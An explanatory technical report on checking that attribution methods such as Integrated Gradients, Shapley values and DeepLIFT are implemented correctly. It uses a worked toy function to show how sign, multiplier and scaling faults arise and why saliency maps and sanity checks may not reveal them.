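# Checking that interpretability attribution methods are implemented correctly

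## What is an attribution, and when has it been computed correctly?

An attribution method explains a machine-learning model's output for a particular input by assigning each feature a number, called its attribution, for its contribution to that output. A feature might be income in a model that scores loan applications, a pixel in an image classifier, or a word fragment in a language model. Engineers use attributions to debug models, and specialists may use them to decide whether to trust a prediction. For example, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, and a doctor can check whether the large attributions fall on lesions. Researchers also attribute outputs to components inside a model. Attribution patching, for instance, uses gradients to estimate the effect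 of replacing one internal value.

The program that computes these numbers can be wrong. If someone drops a minus sign, the code still runs and returns one number per feature. Whether the result is correct depends on which mathematical definition the programmer set out to compute. That definition is the specification, and an implementation fault is a place where the code departs from it.

### A model small enough to work by hand

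Take the following function as the model:

f(x1, x2, x3) = 3·x1 − 4·x2 + x1·x2

A deep network is much larger, but it also takes in a list of numbers and returns a number. A classifier returns one score per class, and the user picks which score to explain. The third feature has no effect on the output, and is included because real models also receive features like this. For the input x = (3, 2, 5), the output is 9 − 8 + 6 = 7.

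How much of the output of 7 is due to x1 depends on what the input is compared with. Sundararajan and colleagues use a reference input, the baseline x', to model the absence of a cause, because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with the case where the cause is absent. They use a black picture for images and an all-zero embedding for text (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network). Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, also lists padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as options for language models. In this example, the baseline is x' = (1, 0, 1), which gives an output of 3, so the attributions have to account for a change of 4.

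### The gradient, and why it is not enough

The gradient of a function is the list of its partial derivatives. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others are held fixed. For the worked function, the gradient is (3 + x2, −4 + x1, 0), which equals (5, −1, 0) at x.

The plainest attribution method reports the gradient itself. Even here two definitions are in circulation, one that keeps the sign and one that takes the absolute value, so a program that returns (5, 1, 0) is correct if its specification includes the absolute value and faulty if it does not. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value:

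gradient × input for feature i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

That gives (15, −2, 0), which sums to 13. The arithmetic is correct, but the total matches neither the output of 7 nor the change of 4. As Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, gradient times input adds up to the change in output only when the model is linear, and the product x1·x2 makes this model nonlinear.

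A worse problem with gradients is that they describe the function at a single point, where it may be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, an operation very common in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so x gets no credit for the change even though it is the model's only feature.

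### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat regions by looking at the gradient all the way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, the model's input moves along the straight line from x' to x. Because the interval has length one, the integral is an average. A feature's attribution is therefore its average gradient along the line, multiplied by its change from x' to x.

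For the worked function, the point on the line at position α is (1 + 2α, 2α, 1 + 4α). Putting that point into the gradient gives (3 + 2α, −3 + 2α, 0). The average of α between 0 and 1 is one half, so the average gradients are (4, −2, 0). The features travelled distances of (2, 2, 4). Multiplying the two lists gives the attributions:

(4 × 2, −2 × 2, 0 × 4) = (8, −4, 0)

The attributions sum to 4, which is 7 − 3. This property is called completeness, though other papers call it additivity, efficiency, local accuracy or conservation. It holds for Integrated Gradients on almost any network, and programmers use it as a partial check on their code. The third feature changed the most but correctly receives an attribution of zero. In the flat-function example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature receives the full attribution of 1.

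### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost among the players who ran it up. In attribution the features are the players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all d features, S ranges over every subset of N that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are "present". The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering of the features. The attribution to feature i is therefore the change in the output when i is added, averaged over all orders of adding the features one at a time.

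The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be absent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the version in which absent features take their baseline values Baseline Shapley. Three features have six possible orders, but changing the value of x3 never affects the output, so only the order of x1 and x2 matters.

| Order of change | Output at the baseline | After the first change | After the second change | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
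|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 6 | −2 |
| x2, then x1 | 3 | −3 | 7 | 10 | −6 |
| Average | | | | 8 | −4 |

The Shapley values are (8, −4, 0), the same as Integrated Gradients. That is a consequence of the function's form. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two methods coincide whenever the model is a sum of single-feature terms and plain products of different features. (*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) credits Sun and Sundararajan with noting the match in 2011.)

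Squaring one factor breaks the match between Integrated Gradients and Shapley. For the model x1·x2² and a move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the formulas that Feng and colleagues derive give (1/3, 2/3) for Integrated Gradients and (1/2, 1/2) for Shapley. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, in which the model returns the smaller of two features. When the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly. They call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". Anyone who tests a Shapley program against an Integrated Gradients program therefore needs a test function on which the two methods agree, or correct code will look broken.

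Computing exact Shapley values for a model with d features requires the model's output for all 2^d subsets of those features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Software such as SHAP, a widely used library and family of methods, therefore estimates the values from samples or takes advantage of the structure of certain models, such as decision trees.

DeepLIFT compares every unit's activation with its activation on the baseline and passes the differences back through the network, so that the attributions sum to the change in output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output value and redistributes it backwards one layer at a time, keeping the total constant.

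A formula for f does not determine the correct DeepLIFT or LRP attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues present two small networks that return identical outputs for every input, yet each method gives the two networks different attributions. Sarpong and Commey are inconsistent on this point. One of their tables lists both methods as unaffected by how the network is built under standard rules, while another marks the same property as conditional. The counterexample favours the conditional entry. Checking a DeepLIFT program therefore requires the network itself and the exact propagation rule.

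### Four questions about a suspicious number

If a program for Integrated Gradients returns something other than (8, −4, 0) on the worked function, the code may still be correct.

If the code keeps returning (8, 4, 0) with the stated baseline, however many points along the line it uses, then it does not match its specification. The missing minus sign has to be fixed in the code, because more computation will not restore it.

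If it returns (8.1, −3.9, 0), the likely cause is approximation error. Code usually cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so Sundararajan and colleagues average the gradient at m evenly spaced points, the last of them at x itself. On the worked function this gives (8 + 2/m, −4 + 2/m, 0), which is (10, −2, 0) with one step, (8.1, −3.9, 0) with 20 and about (8.007, −3.993, 0) with 300. A program that used the midpoint of each interval instead would be exact after a single step, because this particular gradient changes at a constant rate along the line. Both programs are correct and differ only in their approximation error. In practice Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 on a highly nonlinear translation network. Sampled Shapley values also have approximation error, with a variance inversely proportional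 to the number of random orders. However, a check with a 5% tolerance will miss any fault that shifts the numbers by less than 5%.

If the program returns (12, −5, 0), it probably used a baseline of zeros. That answer is correct for x' = (0, 0, 0), and it sums to 7, the change in output from that baseline. Sarpong and Commey also show that the correct attribution depends on the baseline. For the function x1·x2 at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) from a baseline of (1, 0). They trace such differences to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. Experts disagree about whether a choice suits the purpose, which is a question about the specification.

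The sharpest disagreement is over how to treat absent features. Baseline Shapley sets them to baseline values, while the conditional version of the Shapley value averages the model's output over the data points that share the present features' values. Sundararajan and Najmi apply the conditional version to a model that computes y² and ignores its other input, x. In their toy data, x is 5 only when y is 5, and at the point (5, 5) each feature gets about 11.25. A programmer who saw that value for an unused feature would reasonably look for a bug, but it is correct under this specification. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on a real diabetes dataset so that it ignored seven of the ten features. The conditional version gave the ignored features non-zero attributions, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. They argue for avoiding the conditional version because of this result.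 Sarpong and Commey report that others defend it because the baseline version evaluates the model on combinations of features that never occur in the data.

Researchers have also long argued over whether Integrated Gradients is the uniquely right method of its kind, but that question is separate from whether a given program computes the integral correctly. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims have been found, and gives four new sets of axioms that single the method out within a class.

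Finally, correct attributions can look strange because the model itself behaves strangely. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. The network's architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same number and kinds of bonds contributed identically. Someone unaware of this could mistake the result for an indexing bug in the explanation code.

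This report covers the first of these problems, whether the code matches its specification. The others matter because each can look like an implementation fault or hide one. Their remedies also differ: approximation error requires more steps, a disputed specification requires an argument about purposes, and an unsound model must be replaced with a better one.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist that would help to distinguish the problems. A study following it would state the model and the exact output being explained, the features, the baseline, the treatment of absent features, the path or sampling scheme, the axioms that the method satisfies, and the approximation budget with its random seeds. It would also report a randomisation test (checking whether the attributions change when the model's weights or training labels are randomised), a measure of faithfulness or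 stability, and the known failure modes that apply. Sarpong and Commey do not claim that the field has adopted the checklist.

The first few items amount to a written specification, which is needed to judge whether code is faulty. But no item directly requires evidence that the program computes what the study states. One of Sarpong and Commey's sample reports gives an integration error below 1%, measured against a run with 2,000 steps. This comparison is a good way to measure approximation error, but if both runs use the same code, it won't reveal a flipped sign, because both results will contain it. Sarpong and Commey do warn that a property may hold for the textbook formula and fail in a particular piece of software.

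### Why a fault gives no signal

We can find the correct attribution for the worked function with a few lines of algebra. For a real network, there is usually no known correct attribution to compare with, and Sarpong and Commey state that no ground-truth attribution exists. For example, a doctor can grade each image in a dataset of eye photographs, which lets us count the model's errors, but no one can label each pixel with its true contribution to the network's score.

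The available substitutes tend to measure something else. Bau Lab's notes describe ablation, which removes one feature at a time and records the drop in output, as "ground truth" for validating other methods. On the worked function, setting x1 back to its baseline value lowers the output by 10, and setting x2 back raises it by 2, so ablation gives (10, −2, 0). Correct Integrated Gradients code would fail a check against these values. Agreement between different methods on a real model is no better a guide. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so we should expect large discrepancies even between correct implementations.

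In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the model or from the effects of altering the data. They considered deleting the highest-ranked pixels and measuring the drop in the score, but the score might drop merely because the network had never seen images altered in this way. They also considered measuring how much attribution lands inside a hand-drawn box around the object, but a network may legitimately use a leaf outside the box as well as the butterfly inside it. They turned instead to axioms, which rule out certain defects in the formula. A proof about the formula applies to a program only if the program computes that formula, so the axioms cannot show that an implementation is correct.

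A bad enough mistake in training code tends to show up in the training loss, the error score that training reduces, or in lower accuracy on held-out data. Explanation code usually runs after training and doesn't change the model, so even reversing the sign of every attribution would leave the model's predictions, loss and accuracy unchanged.

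## How do wrong signs, missing multipliers and scaling errors get into the code?

A program for Integrated Gradients is short. With 50 points on the line, the calculation for the worked function needs only four steps:

```
points    = baseline + alpha * (x - baseline)    for 50 values of alpha
gradients = gradient of the chosen output at each point
average   = sum of the gradients / 50
result    = average * (x - baseline)
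```

With the midpoints of 50 equal intervals, the program returns the correct result, (8, −4, 0). Most of the faults below change one of the program's lines or give that line the wrong input.

### Signs

Writing (baseline − x) in the last line gives (−8, 4, 0). Swapping the baseline and the input when calling a correct function has the same effect, because the program then follows the same path in the opposite direction.

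A reversed sign can also come from training code. A classifier usually computes a raw score, called a logit, and converts it into a probability p. Training reduces a loss, which for an example of the positive class is −log p. Someone who adapts a training script to compute attributions may leave the loss in place as the quantity to explain, but the loss falls when the logit rises. By the chain rule:

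gradient of the loss = −(1 − p) × gradient of the logit

At p = 0.99 the factor is −0.01, so every gradient changes sign and shrinks a hundredfold. If the function in the worked example is the logit, p is about 0.95 at the baseline and 0.999 at the input, and the factor goes from −0.047 to −0.0009 along the line between them. Integrated Gradients of the loss is then about (−0.15, 0.10, 0). The proportions also change, because the factor gives most of the weight to points near the baseline.

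For a negative example, the loss is −log(1 − p) and the factor is +p, so the sign stays the same. This fault therefore reverses the signs of the attributions for positive examples only. Two sign faults can also cancel. If the code uses the loss and subtracts in the wrong order, it returns (0.15, −0.10, 0), and a programmer who fixes only the subtraction will make the signs wrong.

Developers can make this mistake while following common advice. PyTorch is a widely used framework for neural networks. In its forum thread *Are there any ideas to compute the gradients of the provided prediction*, a respondent advises the user to call the gradient routine on "a scalar value calculated from your network output". The logit, the probability and the loss all fit that description. Attributing the loss is legitimate if the specification requires it, but a negative attribution then means that the feature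 lowered the loss.

### The multiplier

Leaving out the multiplication in the last line returns the average gradient, (4, −2, 0). The omission may be a mistake or deliberate. Captum, Meta's open-source attribution library for PyTorch, lets users turn the multiplication off with the `multiply_by_inputs` option, which is on by default. Captum's reference page for the method, *Integrated Gradients*, calls the result global attribution with the multiplier and local attribution without it.

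The local setting's value of 4 means that, on average along the line, the output rises by 4 for each unit of x1. The global setting's value of 8 is the credit for moving x1 from 1 to 3. The TruLens library has a similar switch, which TruLens' *Attribution Methods* describes as converting from "influence space" to "attribution space". A reader can't tell whether (4, −2, 0) is a fault without knowing which setting the programmer meant to use.

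Captum can also report the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output. Its source code computes this gap whether or not the multiplier is on. With the multiplier off, the gap for the worked function should therefore be 2 − 4 = −2, even though the program has run as the user configured it.

The option's name is a little misleading, since for Integrated Gradients Captum multiplies by the input minus the baseline. For a layer inside the network, it multiplies by the layer's activations on the input minus its activations on the baseline. Someone who takes the name literally and writes `average * x` gets (12, −4, 0). That multiplication is correct in gradient times input, which Captum provides as a separate method, so copying the line from there into Integrated Gradients can introduce the fault.

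Multiplying by x gives the correct result when the baseline is zero, because x − 0 is x. Captum uses a baseline of zero by default. A programmer who copied this convention and tested only the default would see correct results, and the fault would appear only when someone chose a different baseline. It would also be easy to misdiagnose, because (12, −4, 0) differs by a single digit from (12, −5, 0), the correct answer for a baseline of zeros.

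### Scale

Forgetting to divide by the number of steps gives attributions of (400, −200, 0) with 50 steps and (800, −400, 0) with 100. Attributions that grow with the number of steps indicate this fault, since approximation error would shrink.

A sum is sometimes correct, though. Captum multiplies each gradient by its step size before adding them up, so the step sizes already include the division. Changing the sum to a mean would divide twice and give (0.16, −0.08, 0).

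Dropping the step sizes and taking an ordinary mean causes a subtler problem. By default, Captum uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, an integration rule that spaces its points unevenly and gives them unequal weights. The points are symmetric about the middle of the line and the worked function's gradient changes at a constant rate, so an unweighted mean still gives exactly (8, −4, 0), and a test on that function alone would miss the fault. On the function x³, moving from 0 to 1, the unweighted mean with 50 points is about 1.121, but the correct value is 1. More points don't help, because the result converges to 1.125.

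Some coding mistakes cause errors that shrink with more steps, just as approximation error does. For example, fifty equal intervals have 51 endpoints, and a program that adds the gradients at all 51 but divides by 50 returns (8.16, −4.08, 0). With 1,000 intervals, the same counting mistake gives (8.008, −4.004, 0).

Another scaling error comes from averaging over a batch, the group of inputs that a program processes together. Training code often averages the loss this way, but if attribution code averages the outputs, it divides each input's gradient by the batch size. In a batch of 32, the worked example gets (0.25, −0.125, 0). If the dataset has 1,000 examples, the last batch holds only 8, and the same input would get (1, −0.5, 0) there, four times as much, only because of its position in the file. Summing the outputs avoids the problem, as long as the examples don't influence one another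 inside the model.

PyTorch also adds each new gradient to the one already stored for a tensor (an array of numbers) until the program clears it. Computing the plain gradient of the worked function three times in a row can therefore return (5, −1, 0), (10, −2, 0) and (15, −3, 0). In an Integrated Gradients loop, this accumulation can also change the ratios between attributions. If the program moves one tensor along the line, reads its stored gradient at each of the 50 midpoints and never clears it, it counts early gradients many more times than late ones. The result is about (187, −119, 0), in which x1's attribution is 1.6 times the size of x2's instead of twice the size.

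Finally, the gradient and the difference may be in different units. Suppose the data file stores x1 multiplied by ten and the program divides it by ten before running the model. The average gradient with respect to the model's input is still 4, but the difference in the file's units is 20. Multiplying the two gives (80, −4, 0).

*Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* (Nain, 2020), an official code example for the Keras framework, appears to contain this mistake. It explains the predictions of Xception, an image classifier. The code interpolates between the baseline and the image in raw pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. It then rescales each interpolated image to run from −1 to 1, as Xception requires, and takes gradients with respect to the rescaled image. Finally, it multiplies the average of those gradients by the difference in raw pixel values. Because the rescaling divides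 pixel values by 127.5, the chain rule requires dividing the gradients by 127.5 as well, which the code doesn't do.

Every attribution should therefore be 127.5 times too large. Nobody seems to have reported this as a bug, and the practical harm is probably small, because multiplying every attribution by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of the pixels. If the preprocessing scaled each colour channel differently, the same code would also distort comparisons between channels.

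### The wrong output, order or mode

A program can do the arithmetic correctly but explain the wrong output. Captum's *FAQ* describes how the user picks the class score to explain by passing a target index. Indices start at zero, so index 3 is the fourth class. If a two-class model has outputs −f and f, choosing index 0 instead of 1 gives (−8, 4, 0) for the worked function. A reversed subtraction gives the same result, so a programmer can't tell from the numbers alone which line to repair.

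When inputs in a batch have different target classes, the code must also keep each input matched to its own class as it makes copies. Captum's Integrated Gradients code repeats the whole batch once per step, so inputs A and B appear in the order A, B, A, B. Captum's DeepLiftShap, which averages DeepLIFT attributions over several baselines, repeats each input in turn, which gives A, A, B, B. A programmer who used the first order for the targets and the second for the inputs would pair half of these rows with the wrong class, and tests that use one input at a time would not catch the mistake.

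Swapping the first two features in the output gives (−4, 8, 0). The equivalent mistake on images is swapping height and width. For a 32 × 32 image, the result still has the expected shape, so the swap doesn't cause a shape error. A non-square test image makes the mistake much easier to catch because the shapes no longer match.

Dropout causes a different problem if left on after training. This training technique sets randomly chosen internal values to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate. Users are supposed to turn it off after training by switching the model to evaluation mode. For example, dropout might act on the product x1·x2 in the worked function, removing it half the time and doubling it otherwise. If one random choice held for the whole line, the attributions would be either (6, −8, 0) or (10, 0, 0).

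Normally the program makes a fresh choice at every point. With 50 points, the results then scatter around (8, −4, 0), with a typical error of about 0.3 for x1 and 0.6 for x2. The scatter looks like sampling error and shrinks with more points, but Integrated Gradients with a fixed set of points has no random sampling, so visibly different answers from two runs strongly suggest this bug. In a deeper network, the results may not centre on the correct values, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the missing activations.

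One error message can lead users into this fault. On graphics cards, PyTorch may run recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one item at a time) through Nvidia's cuDNN library, which can't compute their gradients in evaluation mode. The program stops with a message that the backward pass "can only be called in training mode". Switching to training mode removes the error but also turns on any dropout in the model. The Captum FAQ recommends disabling cuDNN instead.

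### The same faults on a second input

At x = (3, 2, 5), leaving out the multiplier looks fairly harmless because x1 and x2 are both 2 above the baseline, so the fault halves both attributions and keeps their order. At x = (2, 4, 5) with the same baseline, the average gradient is (5, −2.5, 0) and the differences from the baseline are (1, 4, 4), so the correct attributions are (5, −10, 0).

| Fault | Last step as coded | x = (3, 2, 5) | x = (2, 4, 5) |
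|---|---|---|---|
| None | average × (x − x') | (8, −4, 0) | (5, −10, 0) |
| Subtraction reversed | average × (x' − x) | (−8, 4, 0) | (−5, 10, 0) |
| Multiplier missing | average | (4, −2, 0) | (5, −2.5, 0) |
| Input used as multiplier | average × x | (12, −4, 0) | (10, −10, 0) |
| 50 steps summed | sum × (x − x') | (400, −200, 0) | (250, −500, 0) |
| First two features swapped | correct, then reordered | (−4, 8, 0) | (−10, 5, 0) |

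Without the multiplier, x1 ranks first, although x2 contributed twice as much to the change. Multiplying by x instead produces a tie. This kind of fault may be fairly hard to notice in images because all the pixels share one scale. The effect can be larger in a loan model, where income may differ from its baseline by thousands and the number of credit cards by one or two, so dropping the multiplier can reorder the whole list.

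Rescaling attributions to the required total does not reliably correct them. In the PyTorch forum thread *IG & KernelShap do not add up to prediction?*, the attributions didn't add up to the model's output but could be rescaled until they did. This is little help in finding the cause, since any set of numbers with a non-zero total can be rescaled to any other total. On the first input, doubling (4, −2, 0) to reach the required total of 4 happens to give the right answer. On the second input, the output changes from 3 to −2, so the attributions must sum to −5. Rescaling (5, −2.5, 0) to that total gives (−10, 5, 0), which has both signs wrong.

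### Methods that replace the gradient

Integrated Gradients uses the framework's gradients unchanged, but DeepLIFT has to replace the gradient at each nonlinear operation with the change in the operation's output divided by the change in its input. Captum does much of this with hooks, which are functions that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen module (a building block of the network, such as a ReLU) takes part in a forward or backward pass. One hook stores the module's input and output on the module during the forward pass, and another uses them to compute the ratio during the backward pass.

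This breaks if the network uses the same ReLU module twice, because the second use overwrites the values stored by the first. For example, let h = ReLU(x) and y = ReLU(h − 1), and move x from −1 to 3. In the first use, the output rises by 3 while the input rises by 4, a ratio of 3/4. In the second use, the output rises by 2 while the input rises by 3, a ratio of 2/3. Multiplying the ratios by the change of 4 in x gives 2, the actual change in y. A program that used the second ratio in both places would return about 1.78.

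Captum's developers warn in the FAQ against reusing modules with DeepLIFT, and the current source code has a safeguard. The backward hook deletes a module's stored values after using them, so the values are missing when the backward pass reaches an earlier use of the module, and the program stops with an error that mentions reuse. Reuse is harder to notice in attributions to internal layers. According to the FAQ, if a module runs several times, Captum generally computes the attributions for its last run only, so a user who wanted an earlier run would get plausible numbers for the wrong one.

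Reuse is easy to overlook in a network somebody else wrote. In a 2020 exchange that Lightrun reposted as *pytorch captum layerdeeplift fails when used on a maxpooling layer*, a Captum developer told a user to check whether VGG, a standard image classifier, reused its modules, and to redefine the architecture if it did. In 2021 the same developer suspected reused activations when layer-wise relevance propagation failed on another standard network, according to Lightrun's *pytorch captum lrp throws runtimeerror*.

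Both of those users had an error message, but a user in the forum thread *Guided backprop* had none to rely on. They planned to use a single ReLU module for every layer and were "not sure how I'd discover if it was behaving as expected". Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at each ReLU. This rule needs no stored values, so reusing the module should be safe if the hook runs every time. DeepLIFT needs stored values, so a network that works with guided backpropagation may be unsuitable for DeepLIFT.

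Hooks can also miss an operation. If DeepLIFT treats the product x1·x2 as linear, it uses the ordinary gradient at the input, (5, −1, 0), and returns (10, −2, 0) on the worked function. Captum's current source has a rule for products that splits the joint effect evenly between the two factors, which gives (8, −4, 0).

*Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, part of the documentation for tangermeme, a software package for analysing DNA sequence models, describes a real case of a missed operation. The model predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. One part of the model returns 1,000 scores, and a small wrapper multiplies each score by its probability and adds the products to get a single number. The software's list of nonlinear operations did not include that multiplication, so the software used the ordinary gradient for it.

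For a sequence containing a strong binding motif, AGATAAG, the attributions differed from the change in output by between 0.66 and 1.40. After the author registered the operation, the gap fell below one millionth. The faulty attributions still highlighted the motif, but too strongly. The fault mattered more for a weaker motif, GATAA, which the faulty attributions highlighted and the corrected ones did not. The model's prediction for that sequence showed no clear binding pattern either, so a biologist relying on the faulty attributions could have overestimated the binding.

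When the author ran Captum on the same wrapper, it produced the same faulty attributions without a warning. The author makes a competing tool, and the test used an earlier version of Captum. The current source has rules for products and several other operations that hooks can't see, so this example may no longer fail. However, the FAQ still includes a warning that DeepLIFT won't work properly with nonlinear operations called as plain functions.

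Captum has also had a fault in a rule that was on its list, the DeepLIFT rule for max pooling (keeping the largest value in each small region of an image). Between Captum versions 0.5.0 and 0.6.0, the gradient that PyTorch passed to the DeepLIFT code changed from a one-item list to a plain tensor. The rule still took item zero, which had been the whole gradient but was now the gradient for only the first example in the batch, and PyTorch silently copied it to all the others. The rule used this value only where the input and the baseline gave nearly identical activations, which limited the error but made it harder to notice. The Captum source now uses the whole tensor.

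## Why do wrong attributions look right, and do randomisation tests catch them?

People usually view attributions as a picture. For an image classifier, software colours each pixel according to its attribution, which gives a heat map, or saliency map. To draw the map, the software first converts the attributions into brightness values. That conversion often discards their sign and scale, so faults that affect only sign or scale are not visible in the map.

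### What the display removes

When converting attributions to an image, software commonly takes absolute values, so strong negative attributions look as bright as strong positive ones. It also commonly divides every value by the largest, so the brightest pixel always has the value 1. The table shows the results of applying both steps to the correct attributions for the worked function and to three faulty versions.

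| Version | Attributions | Absolute values | Divided by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (8, −4, 0) | (8, 4, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| Sign reversed | (−8, 4, 0) | (8, 4, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| Multiplier missing | (4, −2, 0) | (4, 2, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| 50 steps summed | (400, −200, 0) | (400, 200, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) |

All four versions produce the same picture, so nobody could find these faults by looking at it, however carefully.

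A colour scheme with red for positive and blue for negative would keep the sign, so the reversed version would show x1 in blue. Viewers would recognise this as a fault only if they already knew that x1 raises the output, which is often what they are using the map to find out. They still wouldn't notice the missing multiplier or the undivided sum. On the input (2, 4, 5), leaving out the multiplier makes x1 the brightest feature instead of x2. But both pictures look reasonable, and a viewer who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which is correct.

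Some software instead subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, which can make the picture misleading even when the attribution code is correct. This turns (8, −4, 0) into (1, 0, 0.33), so the unused feature x3 appears a third as bright as x1, while x2, which lowered the output by 4, looks completely dark.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) scales its maps to run from −1 to 1, and acknowledges in a footnote that this can hide properties such as the total of the attributions. It argues that the scaling doesn't affect how people perceive the maps. That is probably true, and it is also why people don't notice when a map's total is wrong.

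### Pictures that resemble the input

An edge detector marks places where an image's brightness changes sharply. It uses no model or training data, so it can't explain a model's output. Yet Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps for Inception v3, an image classifier, looked strikingly similar to an edge detector's output. Guided backpropagation and its variants produced the closest matches. In a photograph of a bird, the edges outline the bird, which is where most viewers expect the evidence for "bird" to be.

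Part of the resemblance comes from convolution, which slides one small grid of weights, called a filter, across the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum. In this network, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLU units. In a uniform patch of sky, neighbouring units are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some units are active and others aren't, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels. Edges can therefore appear in the gradient map even when the filter weights are random.

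Multiplying by the input has a similar effect. The images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, are bright strokes on a background of zeros. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give background pixels an attribution of zero whatever their gradients, so only the strokes can have nonzero attributions. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied inputs by random vectors instead of gradients, the input's structure dominated the result. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that the multiplier carries the input's patterns into the map and makes maps similar regardless of the model's weights. They also warn that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

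An attribution map can therefore show a recognisable digit even when the gradient is wrong. If the code multiplies an image by the gradient for the wrong class, or even for another image in the batch, the map still shows the right digit.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) showed that even a different model can produce a similar map. They computed attributions for clothing images from Fashion-MNIST with two networks, one trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. For Integrated Gradients, the two maps had an average structural similarity index (SSIM) of 0.69. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and equals 1 for identical images. But the average rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels and is 0 when the orders are unrelated, was −0.003. Someone who accidentally loaded the wrong network would probably not notice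 from the map.

### Whether people notice

For the same study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% of them reported some experience with machine learning. The participants took the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw dog photographs with the model's predicted breeds and attribution maps, then rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

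The researchers used four models. The first was sound. They replaced the weights in the second model's last layer with random values, trained the third on shuffled labels, and trained the fourth on photographs in which each dog breed always appeared against its own background, such as beagles in a canyon. In a fifth condition, they gave the sound model breeds it had never seen in training.

Participants firmly rejected the models in the redrawn-layer, shuffled-label and unfamiliar-breed cases, mainly because they predicted the wrong breeds and rarely because of the maps. The model that relied on backgrounds was harder to judge, perhaps because the researchers tested it on photographs with the matching backgrounds, where its predictions were likely to be right. Most participants reported that its maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected, but some still recommended it.

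| Maps shown | Median rating, sound model | Median rating, background-dependent model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

With Integrated Gradients, the mean rating was slightly higher for the background-dependent model (3.05) than for the sound one (2.81). The researchers compared attribution methods within each condition and didn't test this difference, so it may be noise. They also caution that participants could check the breeds for themselves, and that people might use the maps more in a field they don't know.

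This study used defective models and intact attribution code, and the maps were supposed to reveal the models' defects. (The researchers compared their own versions of the methods with public packages, then used the public versions.) A study of faulty code would instead keep the model sound and break the maps. The predicted breeds would then be right, so participants would lose the clue they relied on most. People would probably do no better under those conditions, but this experiment didn't test that.

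### Randomising the weights and the labels

Because inspection is unreliable, Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 to change the model and measure whether the attributions change too. They described their tests as sanity checks to run before using a method, and the field still calls them that. The rationale is that debugging a model requires attributions that depend on what the model has learned.

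Their weight test starts with a trained network and replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers. The tester recomputes the attributions and compares them with the originals, then randomises the next layer down and repeats the comparison, continuing until every layer is random. For Inception v3 this took 17 stages. In a variant, the researchers randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

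Their label test trains a new network on training data with shuffled labels. They trained it until its accuracy on this data exceeded 95%, which a network can reach only by memorising, since the images no longer predict the labels. Its accuracy on new data was no better than guessing. If an attribution method gives the same maps for this network and one trained on the correct labels, its maps contain nothing about the relationship between images and labels.

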